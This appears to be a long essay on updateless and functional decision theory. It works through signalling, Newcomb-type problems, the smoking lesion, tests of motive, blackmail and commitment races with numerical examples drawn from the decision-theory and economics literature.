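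In *Informed Information Design*, Skreta and Koessler (2022) study a designer who knows the state before she decides how much of it to disclose. They call her policy *interim optimal* unless, for some set of states, another policy would give her strictly more in every state in the set when everyone believes the true state is in it. Such a policy must therefore give her at least as much in every state as she would get by revealing that state. Similarly, an Alice with the 10 per cent deck will stay silent only if silence costs her no more than the 10 cents that showing would.

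One of their examples, retold as a sale, shows the loss this limit can cause. A product is good with probability one sixth. The buyer places a small order, worth 2 to the seller, if he thinks the probability that it is good is at least one third, and a large order, worth 3, if he thinks it is at least two thirds.

A seller who doesn't yet know the quality does best to commit to a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass two times in five. A pass raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that the product is good to one third, and the seller earns 1 on average. But a seller who already knows his product is good will not use this test, because he can prove the quality and get the large order. The best test he would accept is one that bad products pass one time in ten. It earns 0.75 on average, so knowing the quality before choosing the test costs the seller a quarter of his average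 earnings.

Private knowledge doesn't hurt Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor in this way, because his best investigation always produces evidence of guilt when the defendant is guilty. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty is therefore certain of a conviction and can't do better. One who knows that the defendant is innocent would prefer a more favourable investigation, but only he would want to change it, so the judge would infer from the change that the defendant is innocent. Skreta and Koessler show that the same holds whenever a single receiver has two possible actions and the designer's preferences do not depend on the state. Whether a choice of policy reveals what the agent knows therefore depends on the payoffs, particularly on whether any version of the agent can do better by choosing a different policy from the others.

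### Choosing before the deck is known

An updateless Alice can choose her policy before she looks through the deck. With decks of 10 and 90 per cent, staying silent with both costs her 25 cents on average, and showing with both costs 50. Showing with only one costs 45.5 cents on average, whichever deck it is. Under UDT, she therefore stays silent with both.

If she then finds that she has the 10 per cent deck, she has to give up 15 cents that she could have saved by showing. With the other deck, the same policy would have saved her 56 cents by reducing her loss from 81 cents to 25. Seen from before she knew the deck, staying silent with both is worth

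0.5 × (−15¢) + 0.5 × 56¢ = 20.5¢

more than showing with the lower deck. This is counterfactual mugging again, with the deck in place of the coin.

The remedy works only if Bob believes that Alice's choice didn't depend on the deck. If he is certain that she chose after looking through it, he says 0.9 whenever she stays silent. She then loses 81 cents with either deck, and would have done better to separate as he expected. Telling him that she chose earlier doesn't help by itself, since an Alice who chose silence because she had seen the 90 per cent deck would say the same. He needs evidence of when she chose, or must understand her reasoning well enough to know that she ignores the deck.

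It may be easier for Alice to show Bob that she never looked. She then has no reason to show, as with a card left face down, and doesn't need to bind herself. More information usually helps a decision-maker, but in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning*, Clark and Li show that a principal who chooses how much to learn may deliberately neglect useful information if she can't commit to how she will use it. In Alice's case, not looking is worth 20.5 cents if Bob can see that she hasn't.

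The vantage point also has to be early enough. Suppose that before choosing her policy Alice gets a private hint about which deck she has, and that the hint is right with probability h. After a hint that the deck is the 10 per cent one, she expects to lose

0.1h + 0.9(1 − h) = 0.9 − 0.8h

by always showing. If Bob expects silence after either hint, this is more than 25 cents as long as h is below about 0.81, and she stays silent. With a more reliable hint she shows, and silence again tells Bob something about the deck. Choosing before the deck is known thus protects her only if she knew little about it at the time, and Bob may not be able to find out how much she knew.

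The choice of vantage point can also matter because the policy a causal agent would have wanted to commit herself to can depend on which earlier time one picks, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Advice to choose in advance therefore needs to specify how far in advance. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, where the box that may hold the million is closed, the predictor bases his prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal agent who chooses at any time after her birth still takes both boxes, because her choice can no longer affect the prediction.

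### Stepping behind one's own values

Alice can imagine not yet knowing her deck, because looking at it didn't change what she wants. Her values are harder to treat this way, since UDT compares policies using an agent's prior and utilities and so doesn't require her to set those utilities aside. If Bob doesn't know what she wants, he may be able to infer it from her choice of policy.

Suppose there are two possible Alices. One is secretive and loses p² dollars as before. The other is candid and loses money the same way Bob does, so she wants his estimate to be accurate and shows her card. If both have the same even deck, and Bob knows this, silence reveals only that Alice is secretive, which costs her nothing.

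Now suppose that the secretive Alice always has the 90 per cent deck and the candid Alice always has the 10 per cent deck, and that Bob thinks the two Alices equally likely. If each does as she likes, Bob infers from silence that he is facing the secretive Alice and that her card is probably High. She loses 81 cents and the candid Alice loses nothing, an average of 40.5 cents. If both stayed silent, Bob would put the probability of High at one half, and each would lose 25 cents. Someone choosing one policy for both, and weighing their losses equally, would choose silence.

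Vladimir Nesov has argued that UDT agents should forget more, to allow such a choice. He proposes that an agent follow a policy chosen by an imagined updateless agent that may have forgotten the original agent's preferences and even the laws of her world. The different people she might have been would all follow this same agent, which would make their conduct coherent. Each would have to judge whether following it was a good idea from what kind of agent it was, before seeing its policy, and conclude that it was. Nesov grants that forgetting too much makes the choice impossible to compute in practice.

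The candid Alice has a strong objection. In the earlier game, an Alice with the 10 per cent deck could be persuaded to stay silent because she might have had the other deck, and would then have wanted the money that silence saved her. The candid Alice cannot reason this way, because if she had been secretive, she would have wanted something she does not want now. An earlier self who shared her present goal would have chosen to show. Silence costs her 25 cents and makes Bob's estimate less accurate, which she wants to avoid, and it benefits only someone whose goal she rejects. Even the figure of 25 cents for the two Alices together assumes that a dollar lost by one counts the same as a dollar lost by the other.

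The candid Alice might still agree if she expected something in return. The secretive Alice might accept a loss for her in other situations, and both could gain from a policy that covered all of these situations. Nesov's condition that each should find the policy a good idea in advance allows such an exchange. But the candid Alice would then be acting on a bargain that served her present values, and she would need a reason to expect the secretive Alice to keep her side of it.

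Defenders of UDT can reply that the theory already deals with Bob's inference. When an agent evaluates a policy, she considers everything that would happen if she had it, including what others would conclude about her. The secretive Alice with the 90 per cent deck knows that Bob will work out her motive from her silence and say 0.9, and she has counted the 81 cents this will cost her. To pass for candid, she would have to show every card, which would cost her 90 cents.

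This answers the charge that UDT overlooks the inference, but the secretive Alice still can't limit her loss to 25 cents unless the candid Alice also stays silent. The candid Alice's values give her no reason to do so.

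## Tests that reward or punish a motive

Alice wants to keep her motive secret, and Bob infers it from what she does, so she can control how much he learns. She couldn't do this with an observer who had another way to learn her motive. How well an updateless agent does therefore depends on whether the observer judges its actions or its motive. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem in decision theory, the observer judges only what the agent will do.

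### Newcomb's problem and fair tests

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the usual version of Newcomb's problem. It has the same sums and predictor as Transparent Newcomb, but only the box with the $1,000 is transparent. The other is closed, so the agent must choose without seeing whether it holds the million. Her expected payoff is $990,000 if she takes only the closed box and $11,000 if she takes both.

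Evidential agents take both boxes when they can see the million, but only the closed box when they can't see inside it. Causal agents take both in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, a close relative of UDT, under which an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so she takes only the closed box.

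Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later David Lewis, argued that problems of this kind unfairly punish rational behaviour. A predictor could certainly reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who pays only people who follow the rule of always choosing the action that comes first in the alphabet. These people would become rich, but nobody would conclude that the rule was a good one.

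Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards an action regardless of how the agent arrived at it. She would also fill the opaque box for someone who avoids transparent boxes out of superstition. The two informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They claim that functional decision theory appears to do better than causal and evidential decision theory across fair problems, provided the agent's beliefs are accurate. They make no such claim about unfair problems, since someone can always punish an agent for using a particular theory.

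According to Yudkowsky's *Updateless decision theories*, the class is wider for updateless theories. It includes problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, even one she never receives. Counterfactual mugging belongs to it because Omega pays on heads based on what the agent would have done on tails. For an agent who updates on what she sees, the class includes only problems in which the payoff depends on what she does given the input she got. Neither class includes problems in which the payoff depends on her reasons or on the algorithm she uses.

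It is hard to say exactly which tests are fair. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent called Fiona follows functional decision theory, and a game punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona does. The payoff depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and a causal agent may win. A better comparison would punish the causal agent for acting as a copy of himself does, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to convert one problem into the other in a principled, general way.

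### Paying for an intention

*Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes Gregory Kavka's 1983 puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay $1 million to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a certain toxin the following afternoon. The toxin makes people painfully ill for a day but does no lasting harm. The payment is for the intention, so the winner doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in her bank account hours before the time for drinking.

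By the afternoon she will have no ordinary reason to drink. If she realises this at midnight, she will expect not to drink and can hardly intend to. She has an excellent reason to intend to drink, but it isn't a reason to drink. An updateless agent can sincerely intend to drink because she is going to. She compares policies beforehand, finds that a million and a day's illness is better than neither, and drinks in the afternoon because that is her policy.

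Whether this counts as a fair problem depends on what the billionaire detects. If everyone who intends to drink does drink, he is in effect predicting an action, as in Newcomb's problem. But if some people intend to drink and later change their minds, he is paying for the intention itself, and these people get the money without the illness. An updateless agent can't plan to be one of them, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink.

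Wapner considers a billionaire who relies on an imperfect lie detector, and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70 to 80 per cent. At 70 per cent, someone who truthfully says that she intends to drink is paid with probability 0.7, and someone who lies about it is paid with probability 0.3. Forming the intention therefore raises her expected payment by $400,000, so she should still form it if she would accept a day's illness for that much.

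### The smoking lesion

An agent can form an intention by settling on a policy, but she can't choose what she likes that way. The *smoking lesion* problem is about what an agent likes, and is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and, in 99 per cent of cases, gives them a fatal cancer that only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer is worth $1 million. The agent does not know whether she has the lesion.

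An evidential agent does not smoke, because smoking would be bad news about her health. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) quotes Lewis's description of this way of choosing as "an irrational policy of managing the news". A causal agent smokes, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. An agent following functional decision theory also smokes, because her cancer does not depend on the output of her decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem the prediction does depend on that output, because the predictor has a model of how she decides.

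Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem by imagining that an agent who follows causal decision theory can commit to a choice in advance. She would commit to taking one box before the predictor makes a prediction, because this would make the million more likely, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this would not make her healthier.

The evidential agent observes her own conduct, infers from it what she likes, and infers from that whether she has the lesion. According to the *tickle defence*, associated with the philosopher Ellery Eells, she doesn't need to make this inference. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, she can notice the desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Once she has accounted for it, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so even an evidential agent can smoke. Soares and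 Levinstein note that the problem needs an agent who is uncertain about her own desires, and they use a different example partly for this reason.

The tickle defence doesn't help someone watching her. He cannot feel what she feels, so if people with the lesion smoke more often, seeing her smoke still gives him evidence that she has it.

### An insurer who sees conduct, and one who sees the lesion

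Suppose that 20 per cent of people have a lesion that makes smoking worth 1 to them, and that nobody else wants to smoke. Each person knows whether she has the lesion. An insurer charges her three times the probability he assigns to her having it.

If the insurer can see only whether she smokes, he concludes that a smoker has the lesion and charges her 3. Smoking leaves a bearer with 1 − 3 = −2. If all bearers abstain, he learns nothing from seeing someone abstain and charges everyone 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Losing 0.6 is better than losing 2, so a bearer abstains.

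If he has a scan that shows the lesion, a bearer loses 3 whether or not she smokes. She ends up with −2 if she smokes and −3 if she abstains, so she smokes.

| What the insurer sees | Bearer who smokes | Bearer who abstains | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct only | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| The lesion itself | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The top row shows the result for everyone else when bearers abstain. A bearer can choose her policy and so control what the insurer infers from it, but she can't control what he reads from the scan.

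An unreliable scan leaves her some control. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time, for bearers and non-bearers alike. If all bearers abstain, a positive result raises the probability of a lesion from 20 to about 69 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to under 3 per cent. An abstaining bearer can then expect to lose about 1.88, slightly less than the 2 she would lose by smoking. Once the scan is right more than about 91 per cent of the time, abstaining is no longer the better choice for all bearers, and some of them start to smoke.

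The bearers who abstain are not acting updatelessly, because they know that they have the lesion and want to avoid paying for it. Someone who chose before knowing whether she had it would compare average losses. If bearers abstain, she loses 0.6 for certain. If bearers smoke and the insurer sees only conduct, she loses 2 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, an average loss of 0.4. She would therefore choose to smoke, and pay the full 3, if she turned out to be a bearer.

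Secrecy isn't worthwhile for her because the premium rises in proportion to the insurer's probability. Hiding the lesion therefore leaves the average premium unchanged and only stops bearers from enjoying a cigarette. Alice, too, would have gained nothing by secrecy if she had lost p dollars instead of p². But to reason this way, a bearer has to think as if she didn't yet know her own taste for smoking. If she won't, she has no reason to give up the 1.4 that abstaining saves her.

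### Robots that do not know what they want

The standard smoking lesion has another weakness. Evidential agents who understand the problem don't smoke, so the supposed correlation between smoking and the lesion would not appear among them. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski tries to fix this and the tickle. He imagines robots that act on their preferences but have no beliefs about what those preferences are, so a robot can learn its preferences only from its own actions.

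Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10. The rest value it at −1. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and no other robots. A smoke-lover that follows causal decision theory smokes, because smoking gains it 10 whatever the hunter does.

An evidential smoke-lover hardly ever smokes. Demski makes every robot act at random on rare occasions, so there is always some smoking. If smoke-lovers smoked freely, any robot that smoked would almost certainly be on the list. But if they smoked no more often than the others, smoking would not be evidence of anything, so they would be happy to smoke. A commenter worked out the rate at which they are indifferent. With equal numbers of the two kinds, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others,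 which is still almost never. A robot that smokes then has a 60 per cent chance of being a smoke-lover instead of 50, and the extra 10 per cent risk of losing 100 exactly offsets the pleasure of 10.

Like the insurer with a perfect scan, the hunter can see the robots' motives, but the evidential robots behave as though he could see only their conduct. They give up smoking and are destroyed just as often. Demski thinks choosing a policy earlier would not help them, because he sees no useful starting point from which they would know less. He admits the robots are badly designed, but doesn't think they are a particularly bad model of one kind of human ignorance about our own values.

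Another commenter blamed the robots' arithmetic, because a smoke-lover allows that it might not be one but still counts smoking as worth 10 in that case. They then devised payoffs for which causal robots do worse than evidential ones. A smoke-lover now gains 10 by smoking if it is about to be killed and loses 90 if it isn't, and other robots never want to smoke. An evidential smoke-lover smokes, because it would infer from its own smoking that it is about to be killed. A causal one assumes even odds of being killed, expects to lose 40 by smoking, and abstains. Someone else replied that the causal robot is right, because a robot that can't look inside itself is not entitled to assume that it is a smoke-lover.

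### The psychopath button

Causal decision theory gives sensible advice in the original smoking lesion. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, looks for cases where the same reasoning gives bad advice. In his best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live with them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

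Let a world without psychopaths be worth 1 to Paul and his own death −50, and let him begin with a 1 per cent probability that he is a psychopath. Pressing the button can't turn him into one, so on a causal calculation it is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

and he should press. But if nine in ten people who press are psychopaths, the expected result given that he presses is

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 50 = −44.9

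Egan concludes that pressing is irrational and that causal decision theory is wrong, though he regrets having no theory to replace it.

Causal decision theorists have several replies. Schwarz argues that Paul should become undecided about pressing and unsure whether he is a psychopath. The more Paul leans towards pressing, the more likely he thinks it is that he is a psychopath, and with the figures above he prefers not to press once that probability passes 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, thinks that the case adds nothing to Newcomb's problem, so anyone whom Newcomb's problem did not persuade to abandon causal decision theory should not be persuaded by this case either. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that considering risk aversion may make the case less troubling.

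If being a psychopath means being disposed to do things like pressing this button, an agent who chooses by policy helps determine whether she is one. Under functional decision theory she refrains because the button would kill her if she were the sort of agent who pressed it. But psychopathy may instead be a brain condition that makes people more likely to press. In that case her decision determines whether the button is pressed but doesn't affect whether pressing it would kill her.

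### A guard with too much integrity to steal

Employers also judge motives. Demski and Garrabrant describe an interviewer hiring a security guard. She wants someone with too much integrity to lie or steal, even if he thought he could get away with it. She is an excellent judge of character, or can simply read the applicant's source code.

Suppose the job is worth 10 to the applicant and a theft is worth another 4. If the interviewer recognises and rejects a would-be thief with probability d, someone who plans to steal can expect 14(1 − d), while someone who will not steal gets 10. Not stealing therefore has the higher expected value when d exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Above that threshold, an applicant who wants only money can adopt a policy of not stealing and keep to it after he is hired, just as the hitchhiker pays after he has been rescued.

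The interviewer still has a reason to prefer someone with integrity. Demski and Garrabrant point out that she may fail to predict a theft that the guard commits as a random experiment, or may see no point in punishing it because it is a one-off. There may also be opportunities that she never thought of and that had no influence on her decision to hire him. An applicant who wants only money does best by stealing on those occasions and no others. He behaves like an honest man in every situation she considered, so she needs to know why he would not steal in those situations to judge what he will do in the others.

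### Is it unfair to judge a motive?

A defender of UDT can say that tests of motive fall outside the fair class, so doing badly on them does not count against the theory. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis defended causal decision theory in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected their complaint, arguing that an agent chooses which boxes to take, but granted that it is unfair to punish her directly for her decision procedure. The distinction is reasonable if the purpose is to compare ways of choosing actions. The insurer with the scan charges a bearer 3 whatever theory she follows, so he gives her no reason to prefer one theory to another.

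Clifton and a coauthor go further and deny that rational choice can be reduced to "winning", since it must rest on principles that are not themselves justified by their results. Anyone who accepts this can call an agent rational even when her rationality makes her lose. But she still loses, and insurers and employers will keep asking about motives even if philosophers find this unfair. They have good reasons to ask, since employers want to predict conduct they can't check and insurers want to estimate risk.

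The complaint also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Most motives affect what a person would do in some situation, and the fair class for updateless theories includes payoffs that depend on conduct under any input. If the interviewer could work out what the guard would do at every opportunity, including the ones nobody has thought of, she would be judging his conduct. He could satisfy her by never stealing in any situation, and his love of money would then give her nothing more to fear. A test remains outside the class if the observer learns of the motive independently of conduct, as the hunter does from his list of serial numbers.

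### Acquiring the motive

If an observer rewards a motive, an agent might try to acquire it. The philosopher David Gauthier, who Yudkowsky and Soares say had ideas similar to theirs, argued that self-interest gives people a reason to become disposed to keep agreements with others who are similarly disposed, even when they could gain by breaking them. His argument allows for people sometimes misreading one another, as long as they recognise the disposition often enough for those who have it to find one another.

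The economist Robert Frank gave emotions this role. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating won't cheat even when nobody could catch him. Because such feelings are hard to fake and often show in a person's face or manner, others can pick him out as a partner. His guilt makes him forgo what he could gain by cheating safely, but people also offer him opportunities that they would not offer someone without it.

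If the guard would feel guilt worth −5 on stealing something worth 4, he does not steal even at an opportunity the interviewer never imagined, so he is now the person she was looking for. An updateless agent that wanted only money might choose to develop such a conscience before the interview, if it knew how, because doing so would serve its desire for money. Afterwards it would no longer want only money, and the conscience would also restrain it when there was no job to be won.

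This remedy works only if the observer cares about the motive itself or the conduct it produces, and the insurer cares about neither. If a bearer trained herself to dislike smoking, the scan would still show the lesion, so she would still pay 3 and would no longer enjoy smoking. A smoke-loving robot that changed its preferences after the hunter had drawn up his list would still be on it.

An agent does not acquire a kind motive by following a decision theory that leads her to cooperate, either. Soares and Levinstein describe an agent who must cooperate with or defect against a psychological twin in another room. If she follows functional decision theory, she cooperates because her twin will reach the same conclusion and the result is better for her. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000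 and the other gets nothing. The same agent would defect against someone who would cooperate whatever she did, because she would gain an extra $1,000. A partner who mistakes her cooperation for kindness can therefore rely on it only while his own choice depends on hers, which is one reason to value partners who cooperate without calculating.

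## Threats against an agent that has decided in advance to refuse

A blackmailer usually knows before he approaches his target that she has a career or a marriage to protect, and he infers that she will pay to protect it. He is wrong if she has decided in advance to refuse every demand. But if he learns this only after making the threat, she must either pay after all or suffer what he threatened. A policy of refusal therefore helps her only if it affects his decision to threaten her.

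### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein make the case for refusal with a problem they call *counterfactual blackmail*. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. If he releases the virus, it stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He dislikes risk, so he will release it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

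An agent that follows causal decision theory pays, because once the virus is out, paying costs the agent $100 million and refusing costs it at least $150 million. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he releases the virus. An agent that chooses by policy compares always paying with never paying. If it never pays, the researcher foresees that he would lose $150 million and get nothing, so he doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing.

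In a variant called *retro blackmail*, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. The agent would benefit from making itself refuse, since he could predict this from the original code. But a causal agent thinks it can't affect a prediction made from an old copy. If it is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, it concludes that the rewrite would make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million, and would give up $49 million to avoid it. Choosing by policy doesn't solve this if the agent still counts only causal effects. It must also recognise, as a UDT agent does, that the researcher's prediction depends on the same reasoning as its own choice.

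An evidential agent can lose money to a researcher who makes no threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's problems, there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. The researcher knows whether the scandal is coming. He asks for $100 million if there is no scandal and he expects the agent to pay, or if there is a scandal and he expects it to refuse. His message explains all this. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and loses $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, all of it from scandals.

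Refusing is safe in this problem even if the researcher misjudges the agent, because he can't cause the scandal. If he mistakes a refuser for a payer, the agent gets a message it can ignore. In counterfactual blackmail, the same mistake costs the agent at least $150 million.

### A threatener who goes by the motive

Suppose that paying costs the target 3 and that the threat costs her 10 if the threatener carries it out. He gains 3 if she pays and loses 1 if she refuses, because carrying out the threat costs him some trouble. If he thinks that she will pay with probability r, making the threat is worth

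3r − (1 − r) = 4r − 1

to him, so he threatens her whenever r is above 25 per cent.

Now suppose the threatener knows that his target has 10 to lose but knows nothing about how she makes decisions. He expects 60 per cent of people with that much at stake to pay. He gains 3 from each payer and loses 1 on each refuser, so the threat is worth 1.4 to him on average. He therefore makes it to everyone in her position, including those who will refuse. A refuser loses 10 and a payer loses 3.

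A refuser does better if the threatener can recognise her. Suppose he recognises refusers with probability d and leaves them alone, but always threatens payers. If a payer loses 3 and a refuser loses 10 when the threat is carried out, a refuser expects to lose 10(1 − d), so refusing is better than paying only when d exceeds 0.7. In general, if a payer loses c and a refuser loses L when the threat is carried out, d must exceed 1 − c/L.

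| | Cost of paying | Cost of the threat | Refusing is better if he recognises refusers more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 3 | 10 | 70% of the time |
| Same demand, worse threat | 3 | 100 | 97% of the time |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 33% of the time |

A policy of refusal is riskiest when the demand is small and the threatened harm is terrible. The more the target has to lose, the more reliably the threatener must recognise refusers for the policy to be worthwhile. He is also likely to be more confident that she will give in.

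He may also mistake payers for refusers. Suppose he judges people of both kinds correctly with probability q. If he spares everyone who looks like a refuser, some payers also escape the threat, so refusing is better only when q exceeds 10/13, or about 77 per cent. But at that accuracy he has no reason to spare apparent refusers. Because 60 per cent of the people in her position are payers, about 31 per cent of those who look like refusers would pay, and a threat is worth making if more than 25 per cent would. He spares them only when q exceeds 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Below that, he gives more weight to what he believes people with her motive do than to what he sees in her.

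Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, used a simulation to test how accurate such judgements must be in a different game. Pairs of agents from a large population played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma after each received an imperfect signal of the other's type. Some agents always cooperated, some always defected, and some followed functional decision theory. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, the functional agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. At about 65 per cent, they began to cooperate with one another and eventually dominated the population. Topper notes that the exact figure depends on the payoffs and other settings he chose. His functional agents also took little risk, because they defected whenever the signal was too weak to be useful.

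A target could be flexible in the same way and refuse only threateners who read people well. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a reason to think that the theory would require this. He points out that a predictor can often foresee a choice without modelling how the agent reasons. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On what he considers the most natural interpretation of functional decision theory, such a prediction does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, so the agent should choose as someone following causal decision theory would.

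By the same reasoning, she should pay a threatener who judges her only by her motive. He would have threatened her whatever her policy was, so she loses 3 by paying and 10 by refusing. But if targets reason this way, a threatener has an incentive not to learn how they make decisions. He can send the same letter to everyone with something to hide, and even people who would have refused a better-informed blackmailer will pay him.

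A defender of the theory can reply that the threatener's figure of 60 per cent depends on what people like the agent do. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in her position reason as she does. If all 40 refuse instead of paying, the share of payers falls from 60 to 20 per cent, and the threatener stops threatening anyone once he notices. She can count on this effect if she regards their choices as the output of the same procedure as hers. But if only 20 in 100 reason as she does, 40 per cent still pay after those 20 switch to refusing. The threatener continues to make threats, and each of the 20 loses 10 instead of 3.

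### Reputation

A threatener who can't tell how a target makes decisions may still know how she responded to earlier threats. Economists have studied this kind of evidence using the example of a chain store. In a puzzle Reinhard Selten published in 1978, a firm has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The firm can respond with a price war, which hurts both sides, or share the market. In the last town, it has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore not deter the last rival, so the firm shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the firm never fights. Selten found this hard to accept because he expected a real firm to try to scare off its rivals.

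In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt about the firm's motive can change this result. Suppose the rivals think the firm might be *tough*, meaning it prefers a price war to sharing and will always fight. A *weak* firm prefers to share, but if it ever does, everyone learns that it is weak, and all the later rivals move in. A weak firm therefore has a reason to fight in the early towns, as a tough one would.

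In Kreps and Wilson's version, a rival gains 1 if he enters and the firm shares, and loses 1 if he enters and it fights. A weak firm gets 0 by sharing, loses 1 by fighting, and gains 2 if the rival stays away. In the last town a weak firm shares, so the rival stays away only if he thinks the firm is more likely to be tough than weak.

Suppose two towns remain and the rivals put the probability of a tough firm at 30 per cent. If weak firms always fought in the first of these towns, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so a weak firm would gain nothing by fighting. But if weak firms never fought there, a fight would convince the last rival that the firm was tough, and a weak firm would then want to fight. In equilibrium, a weak firm fights three times in seven. The first rival faces a 60 per cent chance of a price war, so he stays away even though he thinks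 the firm is probably weak.

If the second-to-last rival did enter and the firm fought, the last rival would raise his probability that the firm is tough from 30 to 50 per cent. If the firm shared the market instead, he would lower that probability to zero. The more towns are left, the smaller the probability needed to deter the next rival. With n towns left, he stays away if he puts the probability that the firm is tough above (1/2)ⁿ. With ten towns left, about one in a thousand is enough.

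A target who has refused earlier threats can deter later ones in the same way, but refusing may not be worthwhile for her. In the example with the threatener, refusing leaves her 7 worse off than paying, and each later threat she prevents leaves her 3 better off, so she must prevent at least three to come out ahead. The later threateners must also hear that she refused. If she refuses a blackmailer and he publishes her secret, her reputation for refusing helps her only if she has other secrets to protect.

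The weak firm can fight without being updateless, because it expects to profit later by deterring rivals. In the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. An updateless refuser would refuse even there, but an observer can't distinguish her from an imitator before the last town.

Reputation depends on doubt about what the target will do, but not necessarily about her motive. The models require only some probability that she will always fight, whatever the reason. A threatener may be certain that she would rather lose 3 than 10 and still wonder whether she will keep to a policy she has decided on. Topper compares an agent that others can partly read to one whose reputation works immediately. In a repeated game, an agent's choice affects how others treat her in later rounds, but if they can read her plans, it affects how they treat her in the current round.

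### Commitment races

So far the threatener has adjusted his behavior to what he knows about the target. But he can also adopt a policy in advance, such as threatening everyone and carrying out the threat against anyone who refuses, whatever he learns about them.

Suppose he expects 60 per cent of targets to give in when they learn of this policy. He then values it at 1.4, as before, and adopts it. The target thinks that 80 per cent of threateners would leave alone someone who is certain to refuse. By refusing she expects to lose 2 on average, compared with 3 if she pays, so she commits herself to refusing whatever she learns. Each has chosen the best policy by their own prior. When they meet, he threatens, she refuses, and he carries out the threat, so she loses 10 and he loses 1.

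Each may know the other's policy perfectly by the time they meet, but under the policies they have chosen, that knowledge doesn't change what either of them does. If he had looked at her policy before choosing his own, he would have left her alone and neither would have lost anything. If she had looked at his first, she would have paid 3. Each therefore has a reason to commit before learning about the other, so that the other has to adjust. This is called a *commitment race*.

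Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, discusses such races in reply to people who expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid conflict by being updateless. He uses the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield but conflict is the worst result for both. If one player waits to see what the other does, and is aggressive only if she yields, he gives her a reason to be aggressive. Even thinking about her incentives can reveal what she is likely to do. So a player who fears that such knowledge will make him yield may commit to being aggressive after hardly any thought. If both players do this, each expecting the other to yield, they end up in conflict.

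Soto sees a basic trade-off between learning and keeping one's bargaining power. An agent that lets its conduct depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but others may exploit that dependence. Soto argues that the agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned, and others could exploit that too. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be following a policy fixed in advance. He concludes that no rule determines, for every prior, which information an agent should act on.

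Soto compares an agent that commits itself early to a gambler who always makes the bet with the highest expected winnings, however large the stake. Such gamblers tend to go broke sooner than those who limit their stakes. An agent that responds to what it learns can avoid the worst conflicts, but Soto acknowledges that it may also lose most of its resources to others who exploit it. He doesn't claim to know which kind of agent would last longer.

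In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to the description of updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a fear of information. An updateless agent learns what it can, then acts as its earlier self would have wanted it to act given that information, so learning doesn't bring it into conflict with its past self or the selves it might have been. In his view, a rational agent should need to avoid information only if someone else punished it for having learned something, and anyone who punished it for that would end up worse off.

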